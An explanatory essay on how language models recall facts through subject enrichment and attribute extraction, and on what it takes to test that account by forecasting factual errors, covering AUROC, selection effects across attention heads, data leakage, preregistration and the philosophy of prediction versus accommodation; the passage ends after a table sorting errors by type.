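# Forecasting a language model's factual errors from its internal mechanisms

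## How does a language model recall a fact, and where can recall fail?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a capable model continues with "Honolulu". It can do this without a search engine or database because training has left traces of the fact in the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers call this factual recall. In a factual prompt, the subject is the entity in question (Barack Obama), the relation is the property to be recalled (city of birth), and the gold answer is the true completion (Honolulu). A factual error is an answer that does not match the gold answer.

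When a language model names the wrong city, its answer reads as smoothly as a correct one, so a reader who doesn't know the fact has little to go on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations that produce them, have a fairly detailed account of how models recall facts correctly. The account also suggests specific ways recall can fail. If those failures leave measurable traces inside the model, measuring them might warn of an error before anyone checks the answer. How much to expect of such a warning depends on what the account claims and how strong the evidence for it is.

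### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 model on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with 1,600 entries in the largest version of GPT-2. Suppose for simplicity that every word of the Obama prompt is one token. The prompt then has eight positions, from "Barack" to "of", each with its own vector.

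The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2, and each layer changes a vector by adding something to it. The running total at a position is the residual stream. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) defines it as the evolving representation of a token on its way from the initial embedding to the final prediction. Two components of each layer do the adding. The attention sublayer computes its update from the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, so it can carry information forward along the sentence. The MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on one position at a time. If h(l) is the vector at some position after layer l, then

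h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

An output layer converts the last layer's vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The most probable token is normally the answer, or the first piece of it.

This design limits where recall can happen. The model has to produce the answer at "of", but the name is at the start of the sentence, and only attention moves information between positions. It moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, so "Obama" is the first position whose vector can reflect the whole name.

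### From "Obama" to "Honolulu"

The standard account of what happens in between comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). They took about 1,200 prompts per model from CounterFact, a dataset of factual prompts, keeping only those the model answered correctly. Their running example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". The Obama prompt is an illustration from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), who use it to retell the same account in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. The numbers below are averages over the prompts of Geva and colleagues.

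Recall begins at "Obama", where the vector takes on many attributes of the person, including his birthplace, through the early and middle layers. This step is called subject enrichment. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* gives an idealised account of how an MLP sublayer could do this for the name Michael Jordan. Once the vector at "Jordan" represents the full name, the MLP uses its weights to link that name to associated facts and adds them to the residual stream.

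Geva and colleagues observed enrichment using the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Normally the output layer acts only on the last layer's vector. The lens applies it to a vector from the middle of the network and lists the highest-scoring tokens. At the last token of "Mark Messier", the name of a Canadian hockey player, layer 25 of GPT-2 yielded mostly unrelated tokens such as "Jr", "era" and "Clarence". At layer 35, the list included "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

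A few examples are weak evidence, so Geva and colleagues defined a measure called the attributes rate. For each subject, they collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it, removed the common ones, and calculated the share of the lens's top 50 tokens that were among the remaining words. At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, while at the other positions they checked, it stayed well below that in the middle and upper layers. The average of the subject's initial token vectors had a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related words appear only as the model processes the subject.

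They then set the MLP updates at that position to zero for ten consecutive early layers, which cut GPT-2's attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average. Doing the same to the attention updates cut it by less than 30%. So the early MLPs add most of the attributes, at least in these models.

Meanwhile the last position, "of", has to receive the information that the answer should be a birthplace and not, say, a spouse. Geva and colleagues established this second step by blocking attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. They blocked a window of neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J) because information could otherwise pass through an adjacent layer. Blocking the relation words reduced the probability by 35–45%. Blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60%, and this larger effect peaked in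 later layers, so the relation information reaches the last position before the subject information does.

In prompts like the Obama one, the subject comes first, so blocking attention to the subject also blocks attention to the first token. Both models lose a good deal of accuracy whenever the last position cannot attend to the first token, whatever that token is, so part of the original effect had nothing to do with facts. When the experimenters exempted the first token from blocking, the maximum drop for the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, but the pattern remained.

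The third step is attribute extraction. Attention in the later layers extracts the requested attribute from the enriched subject and moves it to the last position. Geva and colleagues applied the lens to the attention updates at the last position and counted an extraction event whenever an update's top token matched the model's final answer. At least one such event occurred for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. The MLP sublayers produced matching updates much less often (31.3% and 41%). When the researchers blocked attention to the subject, the extraction rate for GPT-2's attention updates fell to 30.2%.

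Extraction selects the answer from many candidates. When extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens in the lens reading of the subject, and the attention update raised it to first. If the Obama prompt is typical, "Honolulu" would be present at "Obama" but not prominent. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers a subject vector from an early layer, before enrichment was complete, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

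Cheang and colleagues describe the last part slightly differently. In their account, attention in the middle layers carries the subject information to the last position, and the upper layers then extract the attribute from it. The difference is small in theory, but it matters more when choosing the layer and position at which to take a measurement.

### How firm the account is

The logit lens reveals only some of what a vector contains, as nostalgebraist warned from the start. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it fails to produce plausible readings for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A poor reading at the subject may therefore reflect either a poor representation or a lens that does not suit the model or layer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is weakest in early layers, but they doubt that this could explain the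 whole rise in the attributes rate.

Other methods support the broad outline of enrichment followed by extraction. The 2023 *Fact Finding* posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced a narrow task, recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, through Pythia 2.8B, an open research model. The first two layers combined the parts of the athlete's name, the next five MLP layers looked up the sport, and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) carried it to the end of the prompt. By layer 6, a simple linear readout at the final token of the name gave the right sport about 90% of the time.

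The details have held up less well. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze the subject's vector at a given layer, fed that copy to all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get a correct answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. The attribute seems to be usable long before the layer at which the lens showed hockey words for Mark Messier, although this is a loose comparison between different models.

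Hochman and colleagues also searched for the minimal set of layers that could build a usable subject representation, and for about 80% of facts they found a second, different set that worked. They leave open whether a model uses these backup layers when no one intervenes on it. If it does, the model may still answer correctly when the subject representation looks deficient at one layer, and a forecast based on that layer would wrongly predict an error.

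The components that matter most for recall also vary by architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared several model families and confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention contributed more in models based on Qwen. "Weak enrichment" may therefore need to be defined differently, or at least looked for in different components, depending on the model family.

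All four studies examined only successful recall, which limits what they can show about errors. Hochman and colleagues selected 2,000 correctly answered prompts per model, and Choe and colleagues sampled 100. Google DeepMind kept athletes for whom the model put more than 50% probability on the right sport, and noted that such a filter can let in lucky guesses, since a model that picks among three sports at random will be right a third of the time.

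### Two ways to go wrong

Still, a process with distinct steps can break at distinct points, and two failures follow naturally from the account.

Recall can fail when enrichment is too weak. Cheang and colleagues give the example of "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model with no information about her might complete with "Portland". The vector at "Johnston" should then contain little that is specific to her. A lens reading would show name fragments and generic words, much like the early layers for Mark Messier, and the attributes rate would stay low. The later layers would have nothing useful to extract, so the model would produce a city that the rest of the sentence makes likely.

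Extraction can fail even when enrichment succeeds. The vector at "Obama" would then include his birthplace among its attributes, but the attention updates at "of" would not make "Honolulu" the top prediction. They might draw too little information from the subject, or draw the wrong attribute, such as "Chicago", another city with strong ties to Obama. Failure to pass on the relation information would probably also cause extraction to fail, because attention would have no guide to which attribute to extract.

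Forecasting errors from these descriptions is not simple. Nearly a third of GPT-2's correct answers showed no extraction event in attention, so the absence of one is not enough to predict an error. An extraction event also doesn't establish that an answer is correct, because it means only that attention promoted the model's final answer. If attention promotes "Chicago" and the model outputs "Chicago", that counts as an extraction event even if the answer is wrong. In the sample of Geva and colleagues, the final answer was always correct. The two failures may also be hard to tell apart. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights appear to encode the link between subject and answer. Where a head stores part of the fact, a gap in stored knowledge could look like a fault in extraction.

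Tests of models' answers suggest that it is useful to distinguish storing a fact from being able to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, and as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Models encoded obscure facts a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points.

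These results undermine the assumption that a wrong answer means the model lacks the fact, but they don't prove that strong models fail mainly at extraction. Calderon and colleagues looked only at outputs, and their original passages averaged more than a hundred words. That much context might help a model build a better subject representation just as easily as it might help the model pick out the right attribute.

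### Scoring a warning

Most alternatives to predicting errors from the recall mechanism are simpler. The closest is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which was first used to test whether representations contain linguistic properties such as parts of speech. To predict errors, researchers train the probe on activations from answers already marked right or wrong. The probe may work well as a warning system even if no one understands what it detects, but without that understanding it doesn't help test an account of recall.

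Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain how confidence relates to error. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it has no good basis for choosing, so it spreads the probability over many professions, and the one it picks is likely to be wrong.

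A black-box detector judges an answer from the model's outputs alone, without even these probabilities. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues) samples more responses to the same prompt, 20 in the paper's experiments, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of fabrication. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refine this idea by grouping the samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. They note that their method misses errors the model repeats every time. Examining the model's internals could in principle help detect these errors, and it should offer some such benefit to justify requiring full access to the model.

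These signals are usually compared by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen error. Suppose a score gives four correct answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives three errors 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing every correct answer with every error makes 12 pairs. The answers at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three errors, the one at 0.6 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than one. That puts 9 of the 12 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.75. Random guessing would give around 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

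AUROC measures ranking but doesn't set a threshold for flagging errors. In the example, flagging everything below 0.55 catches two of the three errors and raises one false alarm. Flagging everything below 0.75 catches all three but raises two false alarms. Anyone using the score has to choose between these thresholds before seeing the answers.

This account of recall can help forecast errors only if weak enrichment and failed extraction can be detected in new prompts before anyone has checked the answers. That is harder than looking back through the layers after an answer is known to be wrong and finding a step that seems to have gone badly.

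## When does forecasting errors test an explanation of them?

Suppose a model has already given the wrong birthplace for Brenda Johnston. A researcher applies the logit lens to the vector at "Johnston", finds nothing specific to her, and concludes that enrichment was too weak. If the lens had shown many facts about her, the researcher could have blamed extraction instead. An explanation that allows for both kinds of failure can fit almost any single error, so fitting an error that has already happened is weak evidence for it.

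Forecasting errors seems a better test of an explanation than accounting for known errors, because nobody can tailor a forecast to an outcome they haven't seen. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century over whether prediction has this advantage and, if so, why. Their answers affect what counts as a fair test of the recall account.

### Prediction and accommodation

A theory accommodates evidence when someone builds or adjusts it to fit that evidence. It predicts evidence that follows from it without such adjustment. Predictivism is the view that predicted evidence supports a theory more strongly than accommodated evidence does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that William Whewell defended the special weight of predictions in the 1840s, arguing that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by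 chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes should impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later tried to resolve the disagreement by arguing that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some independent reason for it, and that the hypothesis owes its extra strength to that reason rather than to the timing.

Timing alone does seem to be the wrong criterion. Astronomers knew about the anomalous drift in Mercury's orbit well before general relativity explained it, but the drift still counts as strong support for the theory, which Einstein built without using it. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, concludes that it doesn't matter whether the theory or the evidence came first, and that the problem is ad hoc adjustment. His example is a creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC and, when shown fossils, adds that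 God put bone-like objects in the ground. The revised theory fits the fossil record, but a similar revision would have fitted any other record too.

By this standard, a model's wrong answers are good test cases if nobody has used them to choose or tune the signal, even if they have been in a public dataset for years.

Worrall holds that data used to build a theory can support a specific version of it, but only if the general theory is already accepted. For example, a physicist who accepts the wave theory of light can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the spacing of its fringes. The fringes are then excellent evidence for that wavelength, but not for the wave theory itself. Similarly, if weak enrichment causes errors, fitting a threshold to 200 known errors indicates how weak it must be to cause them. The claim that weak enrichment causes errors needs other support. The interventions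 of Geva and colleagues provide some, but only for correct answers.

Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, replaces novelty with severity. She holds that evidence supports a hypothesis if it fits the hypothesis and such a good fit would be unlikely if the hypothesis were false. In her example, she looked for a car whose tail fin matched a dent in her 1976 Camaro, found one belonging to a driver named Smith, and saw silver paint chips on the fin. She used the same evidence to form and to support the hypothesis that Smith hit her car, but the evidence is strong because a car that hadn't hit hers would be unlikely to match so well. By contrast, if someone checks 20 unrelated factors for a correlation and reports whichever one passes the usual 5% significance test, the result is weak evidence, because at least one will pass by chance 64% of the time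 (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Severity also explains why a successful forecast may not help us choose between explanations. A forecast that a model will make more mistakes about obscure people than about presidents will almost certainly be right. But nearly every account of recall leads to that forecast, so its success isn't evidence for one of those accounts over another.

For Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, accommodation is a fault only when the method doesn't guard against overfitting. Real data contain noise, and a flexible enough theory will match the noise along with the pattern. It then does worse on new data, where the noise is different. Statisticians have ways to correct for this without new data. One of them, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how well a model will predict from

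log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. If two theories' scores can be calculated and compared, it makes no difference which theorist saw the data first. But if nobody knows how a theory came about, a successful prediction is a sign that its author did not overfit.

Studies of a model's internals are usually in this last situation. Researchers drop layers after looking at them, change the token position after seeing a plot, and exclude prompts that seem unsuitable. No one records all of these adjustments, so k is unknown.

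The best reply to the claim that timing is irrelevant is a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Their theories and evidence are now identical, but most people would trust the second person more. The probability of guessing 99 flips correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, so the second person probably has a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. The two forecasts then seem about equally good, since anyone can see the pattern. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that even Maher's case reveals no scientifically significant role for time-order.

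Both sides can accept that whether a theory came before or after the errors were seen is a clue to how freely the theorist could adjust it. A researcher who chooses to measure layer 17 after seeing the errors may sincerely believe that it was the natural place to measure, but can't easily show that the errors didn't influence the choice. Choosing the layer before seeing the errors removes that doubt, because the researcher doesn't yet know which choice would fit them.

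One disadvantage of prediction is that accommodated data are less likely to have been manipulated, as Dellsén (2021) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, presumably because someone who is free to adjust the theory has less reason to adjust the data. In error forecasting, the main risk is in marking. A marker deciding whether "New York" matches the gold answer "New York City" may favour the forecast if they know it. Markers should therefore grade answers without seeing the signal.

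### What a search through 1,024 heads will find

The effect of free choice is easy to calculate. LLaMA 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. Suppose a researcher measures how strongly each head attends to the subject on 100 prompts the model answered correctly and 100 it got wrong, then calculates an AUROC for each head. Suppose also that none of the heads carries any information about errors. For m correct answers and n errors, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

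√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)) = √(201 / 120,000) ≈ 0.041

A single head chosen beforehand would score between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. But the largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best head should score around 0.5 + 3.25 × 0.041 ≈ 0.63. On 200 fresh prompts, its expected score is 0.5. Real heads resemble one another to some extent, which reduces the effective number of draws and makes the best score a little lower, but it is still inflated by the selection.

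Such a search can also miss a real signal. If one head had a true AUROC of 0.60, it would score higher than all 1,023 uninformative heads only about one time in five. The researcher would usually report an uninformative head, find that it fails on new prompts, and perhaps conclude that attention doesn't predict errors.

A stricter significance test helps. Dividing the usual 5% by 1,024 raises the bar for a high score to about 0.66. But this correction assumes that the researcher counts every comparison, and choosing a head is only one of the decisions involved:

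- **Layer and token position.** Measuring at the subject's last token, the relation and the last position triples the number of candidates.
- **Sign.** Low attention to the subject might signal failed extraction, but high attention could be a sign that the model is having trouble. If either direction counts as a discovery, the number of candidates doubles. With three positions and two signs, there are 6,144, and the best worthless one should score about 0.65.
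- **Threshold.** A cut-off chosen after seeing the outcomes will make the number of caught errors and false alarms look better than it should.
- **Excluded prompts.** Suppose the researcher discards, as "ambiguous", the ten correct answers with the lowest scores and the ten errors with the highest. That alone lifts a worthless signal from 0.50 to about 0.60.

These choices can produce false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience demonstration in which standard methods detected a response to photographs in a dead salmon's brain. The paper's example uses BERT, an older language model, with random numbers in place of trained weights. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and looked for activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several correlations were statistically significant at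 the 5% level, although the network was untrained.

Correcting for the number of comparisons would eliminate those correlations. Testing on fresh prompts would not eliminate every such spurious result, because even a random network preserves some information about the words it receives, and a probe can use that information on new sentences too. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and comparing the results. For error forecasting, this would mean reading the signal from a randomised copy of the model and checking whether it predicts the trained model's mistakes. If it predicts them as well as the signal from the trained model does, the signal comes from the wording of the prompt, not from recall.

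### From known errors to registered forecasts

Accounting for errors that have already happened is the weakest test of an explanation, because it rules out only explanations that can't fit those errors even after adjustment. Researchers still need this work to find hypotheses, and it can be a stronger test when the explanation leaves little room for choice. For example, old errors could refute an explanation that named one layer, one position and one measure in advance.

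A better test is to choose the signal on one set of prompts and score it on held-out prompts from the same dataset. This rules out a head that scored well by chance, like the one in the calculation above, as long as researchers score the held-out set only once. If they try ten versions and report the best, they are also using the held-out set to choose the signal.

Randomly splitting prompts into training and test sets does not rule out that a detector relies on peculiarities both sets share. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets used to test error detectors. Four of them put both the correct and the fabricated answer into the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a baseline that compared only the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. On the two datasets in which models had written their answers freely, the same baseline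 scored about 0.50. A detector that reads activations could reach 0.98 on HaluEval by picking up the same differences in wording, and a random split would not reveal this.

Shared subjects cause a similar problem. Suppose a dataset has four questions about each of 50 people, and the model answers every question correctly for half of them and incorrectly for the rest. A random split would put questions about most people in both the training and test sets. A probe could then learn which names go with wrong answers and forecast the test questions almost perfectly, without detecting anything about how recall fails. If all the questions about each person were kept in the same set, memorised names would not help and the probe's score would fall to 0.5.

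Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this leakage in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, using ScientistQA, whose questions ask a model to choose between two scientists. On questions where a Llama model knew the relevant facts about both, a probe scored 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 when no scientist appeared in both the training and test data. On the full set, its score fell from 0.808 to 0.626. Their own detector, which removes the most influential phrase from the question and measures how the model's preference shifts, barely changed in score, from 0.917 to 0.908. They also averaged results differently for the two splits, so overlap may not explain the probe's whole drop, but the contrast with the other detector suggests that overlap explains much of it.

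Standard checks may miss a detector's reliance on names. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that shuffling the labels reduced its detectors to chance and that corrupting the gold answers left their inputs unchanged. These are good ways to find out whether a detector uses the gold answers. But shuffling labels prompt by prompt also breaks the link between a person and the model's mistakes about that person, so a detector that relied entirely on names would also fall to chance and pass the check. Splitting the data by subject, so that no person appears in both the training and test sets, solves this problem.

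A signal with no training step, such as a fixed measure of enrichment, can't memorise names. Repeating people across prompts still causes a milder problem, because four questions about one person are not four independent tests. If the model's mistakes cluster by person, 200 prompts about 50 people carry less information than 200 prompts about 200 people, and the standard deviation of 0.041 is too small.

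Tests on new relations, wordings or models are more demanding. Researchers can tune a signal on birthplaces, then apply it unchanged to employers, or to questions instead of unfinished sentences. This rules out signals that work only for the original relation or wording. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that validating an explanation on the data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding, and that interpretability claims should predict when a model will generalise and when it will fail.

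The whole detector, including its threshold, has to stay fixed during the test. Tong and colleagues fitted their detector on scientists and then applied it to athletes, musicians and buildings without further tuning. For Llama, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.931, but balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on correct answers and on errors at a fixed threshold, fell from 0.825 to 0.791. The detector's ranking of answers therefore carried over better than its threshold. For a Qwen model, the same method scored 0.911 on buildings but only 0.724 on musicians, although the two sets also differ in ways other than their subject.

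"Frozen" is harder to define when the model changes, because layer 20 is at a different relative depth in a 28-layer network than in an 80-layer one. Researchers need to decide in advance how to match layers across models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu, for example, took their measurements at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the way through each of 12 models, and fixed those fractions before seeing any results.

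The strongest test is a forecast registered in advance. Researchers record the signal, direction, threshold and pass mark before they see the outcomes, then report every result. This prevents them from quietly revising the claim or reporting results selectively, which outsiders couldn't otherwise detect. As *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) puts it, a claim that misses its pass mark "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), one registered test found a gain of 6.4 points on variants of a maths benchmark. The pass mark was 8.25, so the result had to be recorded as unclear, when it could otherwise easily have been reported as a success.

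Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, registered a larger set of predictions about errors in mathematics. They studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but gets the rest of the arithmetic right. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and the internal direction that seemed to determine the sign, and to set the thresholds for passing each check. They then froze these choices in version control before scoring 2,253 new cases. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six that failed. However, they had already sorted the new solutions into right and wrong, and they predicted how the layers behave and what happens when someone intervenes on them. A forecast of factual errors would also have to specify which new prompts the model will get wrong.

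How far readers can trust a registration depends on its record. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) provides hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the team's frozen files. It acknowledges that the hashes show that the files haven't changed, but not when the team froze them. The prices were already public by then, so readers have to rely on the team's own records that nobody had looked at them. Forecasts about an open model have the same weakness, because anyone can run the prompts privately first. Giving the forecast to a third party, who then writes the prompts, would be more convincing.

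This ranking assumes that each test includes the safeguards of the weaker tests. A registered forecast on prompts from a flawed dataset may well be worse evidence than an unregistered test on new relations, because registration doesn't remove text artefacts or shared subjects.

### What success and failure imply

Even a registered forecast that succeeds on new relations doesn't prove the account behind it. Its effect depends on how likely success would have been anyway:

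odds after success = odds before × P(success | account true) / P(success | account false)

As an invented example, suppose a forecast based on weak enrichment has an 80% chance of success if weak enrichment causes errors. If it doesn't, the forecast still has a 50% chance, because weak enrichment also correlates with something else that goes with errors, such as the subject's popularity. Success then multiplies the odds that weak enrichment causes errors by only 1.6. If the researchers instead compare subjects of equal popularity, the two chances might fall to 60% and 10%. Success is then less likely, but it multiplies the odds by six.

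A measurement can forecast errors well even if it only correlates with their cause. For example, little may appear in the vector at "Johnston" because few documents mention her, and those documents may also disagree about where she was born. The model could then build as full a representation as the documents allow and correctly extract the birthplace it learned, but still answer wrongly because it learned the wrong city. The weak reading would then have forecast an error that weak enrichment did not cause.

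To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which the mechanism and its correlate predict different results, or a signal that they know affects the answer when they change it. Adding more prompts of the same kind will not help.

A failed forecast is ambiguous too, because it shows that the explanation or at least one assumption behind the forecast is wrong, but not which. Worrall cites the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that a theory has no observable consequences until it is combined with further assumptions. To get a forecast from the recall account, a researcher has to assume that the lens reads the vector accurately, that the layer is the right one, and that the model doesn't compensate elsewhere for a deficient layer. Each of these may be false, since the lens reads poorly in some models and Hochman and colleagues found backup layers.

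Agarwal and colleagues located the late layers that write the sign in five models, then tried to reverse wrong signs by subtracting a direction from the residual stream. On one task in Llama-3.3-70B, this flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors. In Phi-4, where the location was equally clear, it flipped almost none, because Phi-4 writes the sign redundantly across about 15 layers and by a much larger margin. The researchers had correctly identified where the model determines the sign, but had wrongly assumed that a single intervention there would be enough to change it.

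Researchers can also measure the wrong signal. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits, which are small sets of components and connections meant to account for some behaviour of a model. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the signals outside it and checking how much the model's output changes. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs produced by automated search methods, the circuit with the better score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on held-out prompts. A researcher who used such a score to decide where to measure could therefore choose the wrong signal even if they started from the right idea.

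A forecast can also perform poorly because the mechanism causes only some of the errors. Suppose weak enrichment causes 20% of a model's mistakes, and a signal ranks all of those below every correct answer but ranks the rest no better than chance. Its overall AUROC is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, which looks weak even though the explanation is correct for that 20% and the signal separates those mistakes perfectly from correct answers.

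If a researcher can blame every failed forecast on the lens, no failure can count against the explanation. Each excuse therefore needs its own test. If the lens was at fault, a better lens should restore the forecast on fresh prompts. It is better still to check the lens before using it to forecast errors, for example by confirming that the signal separates famous people from invented names. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, follows a strict version of this practice. It registered validity checks along with its predictions. When a check failed, it marked the prediction as unscoreable and never converted it to a pass or a failure later. It also registered results that would count as outright refutations, and two of the seven that applied occurred.

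### What the account has to specify

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim about a model's internals needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure, and many current interpretations don't meet these requirements. The standard account of recall meets the first two reasonably well when the model answers correctly. But it was not designed to forecast errors, and using it to do so requires several additions.

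First, researchers must define "weak enrichment" as a number from a particular layer, position and model, which they can calculate without the gold answer. The explanation must also imply whether a higher value should mean more errors or fewer. This is simple for enrichment, since less information about the subject should mean more errors. It is less clear for attention, because a head that attends strongly to the subject may still extract the wrong attribute.

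The account must also specify which errors the signal should catch. A measure taken at the subject's last token should catch the "Portland" answer for Brenda Johnston but miss "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, because the model represents Obama richly and goes wrong later. A general sign of difficulty would probably flag both errors, so a signal that catches only the first is hard to dismiss as a mere correlate. The evidence would be stronger still if a measure of extraction caught only the Obama error on the same prompts.

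Testing this requires sorting the errors into types without using the signal under test, or the argument becomes circular. One option is to ask the model other questions about the same subject. If it correctly names Obama's spouse, profession and party, enrichment has probably not failed altogether. Another is to reword the question and check whether the model gives the right birthplace. This second check requires the gold answer, which is acceptable for grading a forecast afterwards but not for making one.

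## Can a diagnosis that uses the right answer forecast an error?

Many studies of failed recall use the gold answer from the start. A researcher looks for "Honolulu" inside a model that has just answered "Chicago", finds the layers where it is strong or weak, and names the step that seems to have failed. This is an answer-dependent diagnosis because it requires knowing that the right answer is Honolulu. Anyone who knows that can find the error more easily by comparing the gold answer with the model's output, which gives an AUROC of 1.0 without examining the model's internals.

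A forecast needs a signal that researchers can calculate without the right answer, from the prompt, the activations and the model's own answer. It is easy to confuse such a signal with a diagnosis that uses the right answer, since both often come from the same layers and use the same lens.

### Sorting errors by the rank of the gold answer

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, based a rule for sorting errors on the two failures of recall. They took about 80,000 prompts from ParaRel, a dataset of factual sentences with the ending missing, using only relations with one right answer per subject, such as a company's headquarters. Their appendix lists 9,543 queries across 12 relations, so the 80,000 prompts presumably include about eight wordings of each fact.

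They gave the prompts to Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). They took each model's most probable capitalised token as its answer and counted an error if the gold answer did not begin with that token. They dropped any prompt for which none of the model's 50 most probable tokens was capitalised. This filter removed over a third of the prompts for Llama-2 and more than half for GPT-J, so the three models' results come from different sets of prompts.

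To sort the errors, they applied the logit lens to the MLP sublayer's output at the subject's last token, which gave a ranking of the whole vocabulary for every layer. They then took the gold answer's best rank across layers. If that rank was within the top 1% of the vocabulary (320th or better for Llama-2, 502nd or better for the other two models), they concluded that enrichment had worked. The gold answer met this standard for the vast majority of correctly answered prompts but missed it for a large share of errors. They classified those as enrichment errors and all other errors as extraction errors.

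| Model | Prompts kept | Accuracy | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors | Best AUROC for a pure enrichment flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 50,682 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% | 0.61 |
| Pythia | 41,387 | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% | 0.65 |
| GPT-J | 32,477 | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0.84 |

The last column uses each model's share of enrichment errors to repeat the earlier calculation for a flag that catches every error of one kind and no others. For Llama-2, such a flag could catch at most 22.1% of the 25,478 errors, or about 5,600. A real signal might catch more, but only by detecting something other than weak enrichment as Yu and colleagues define it.

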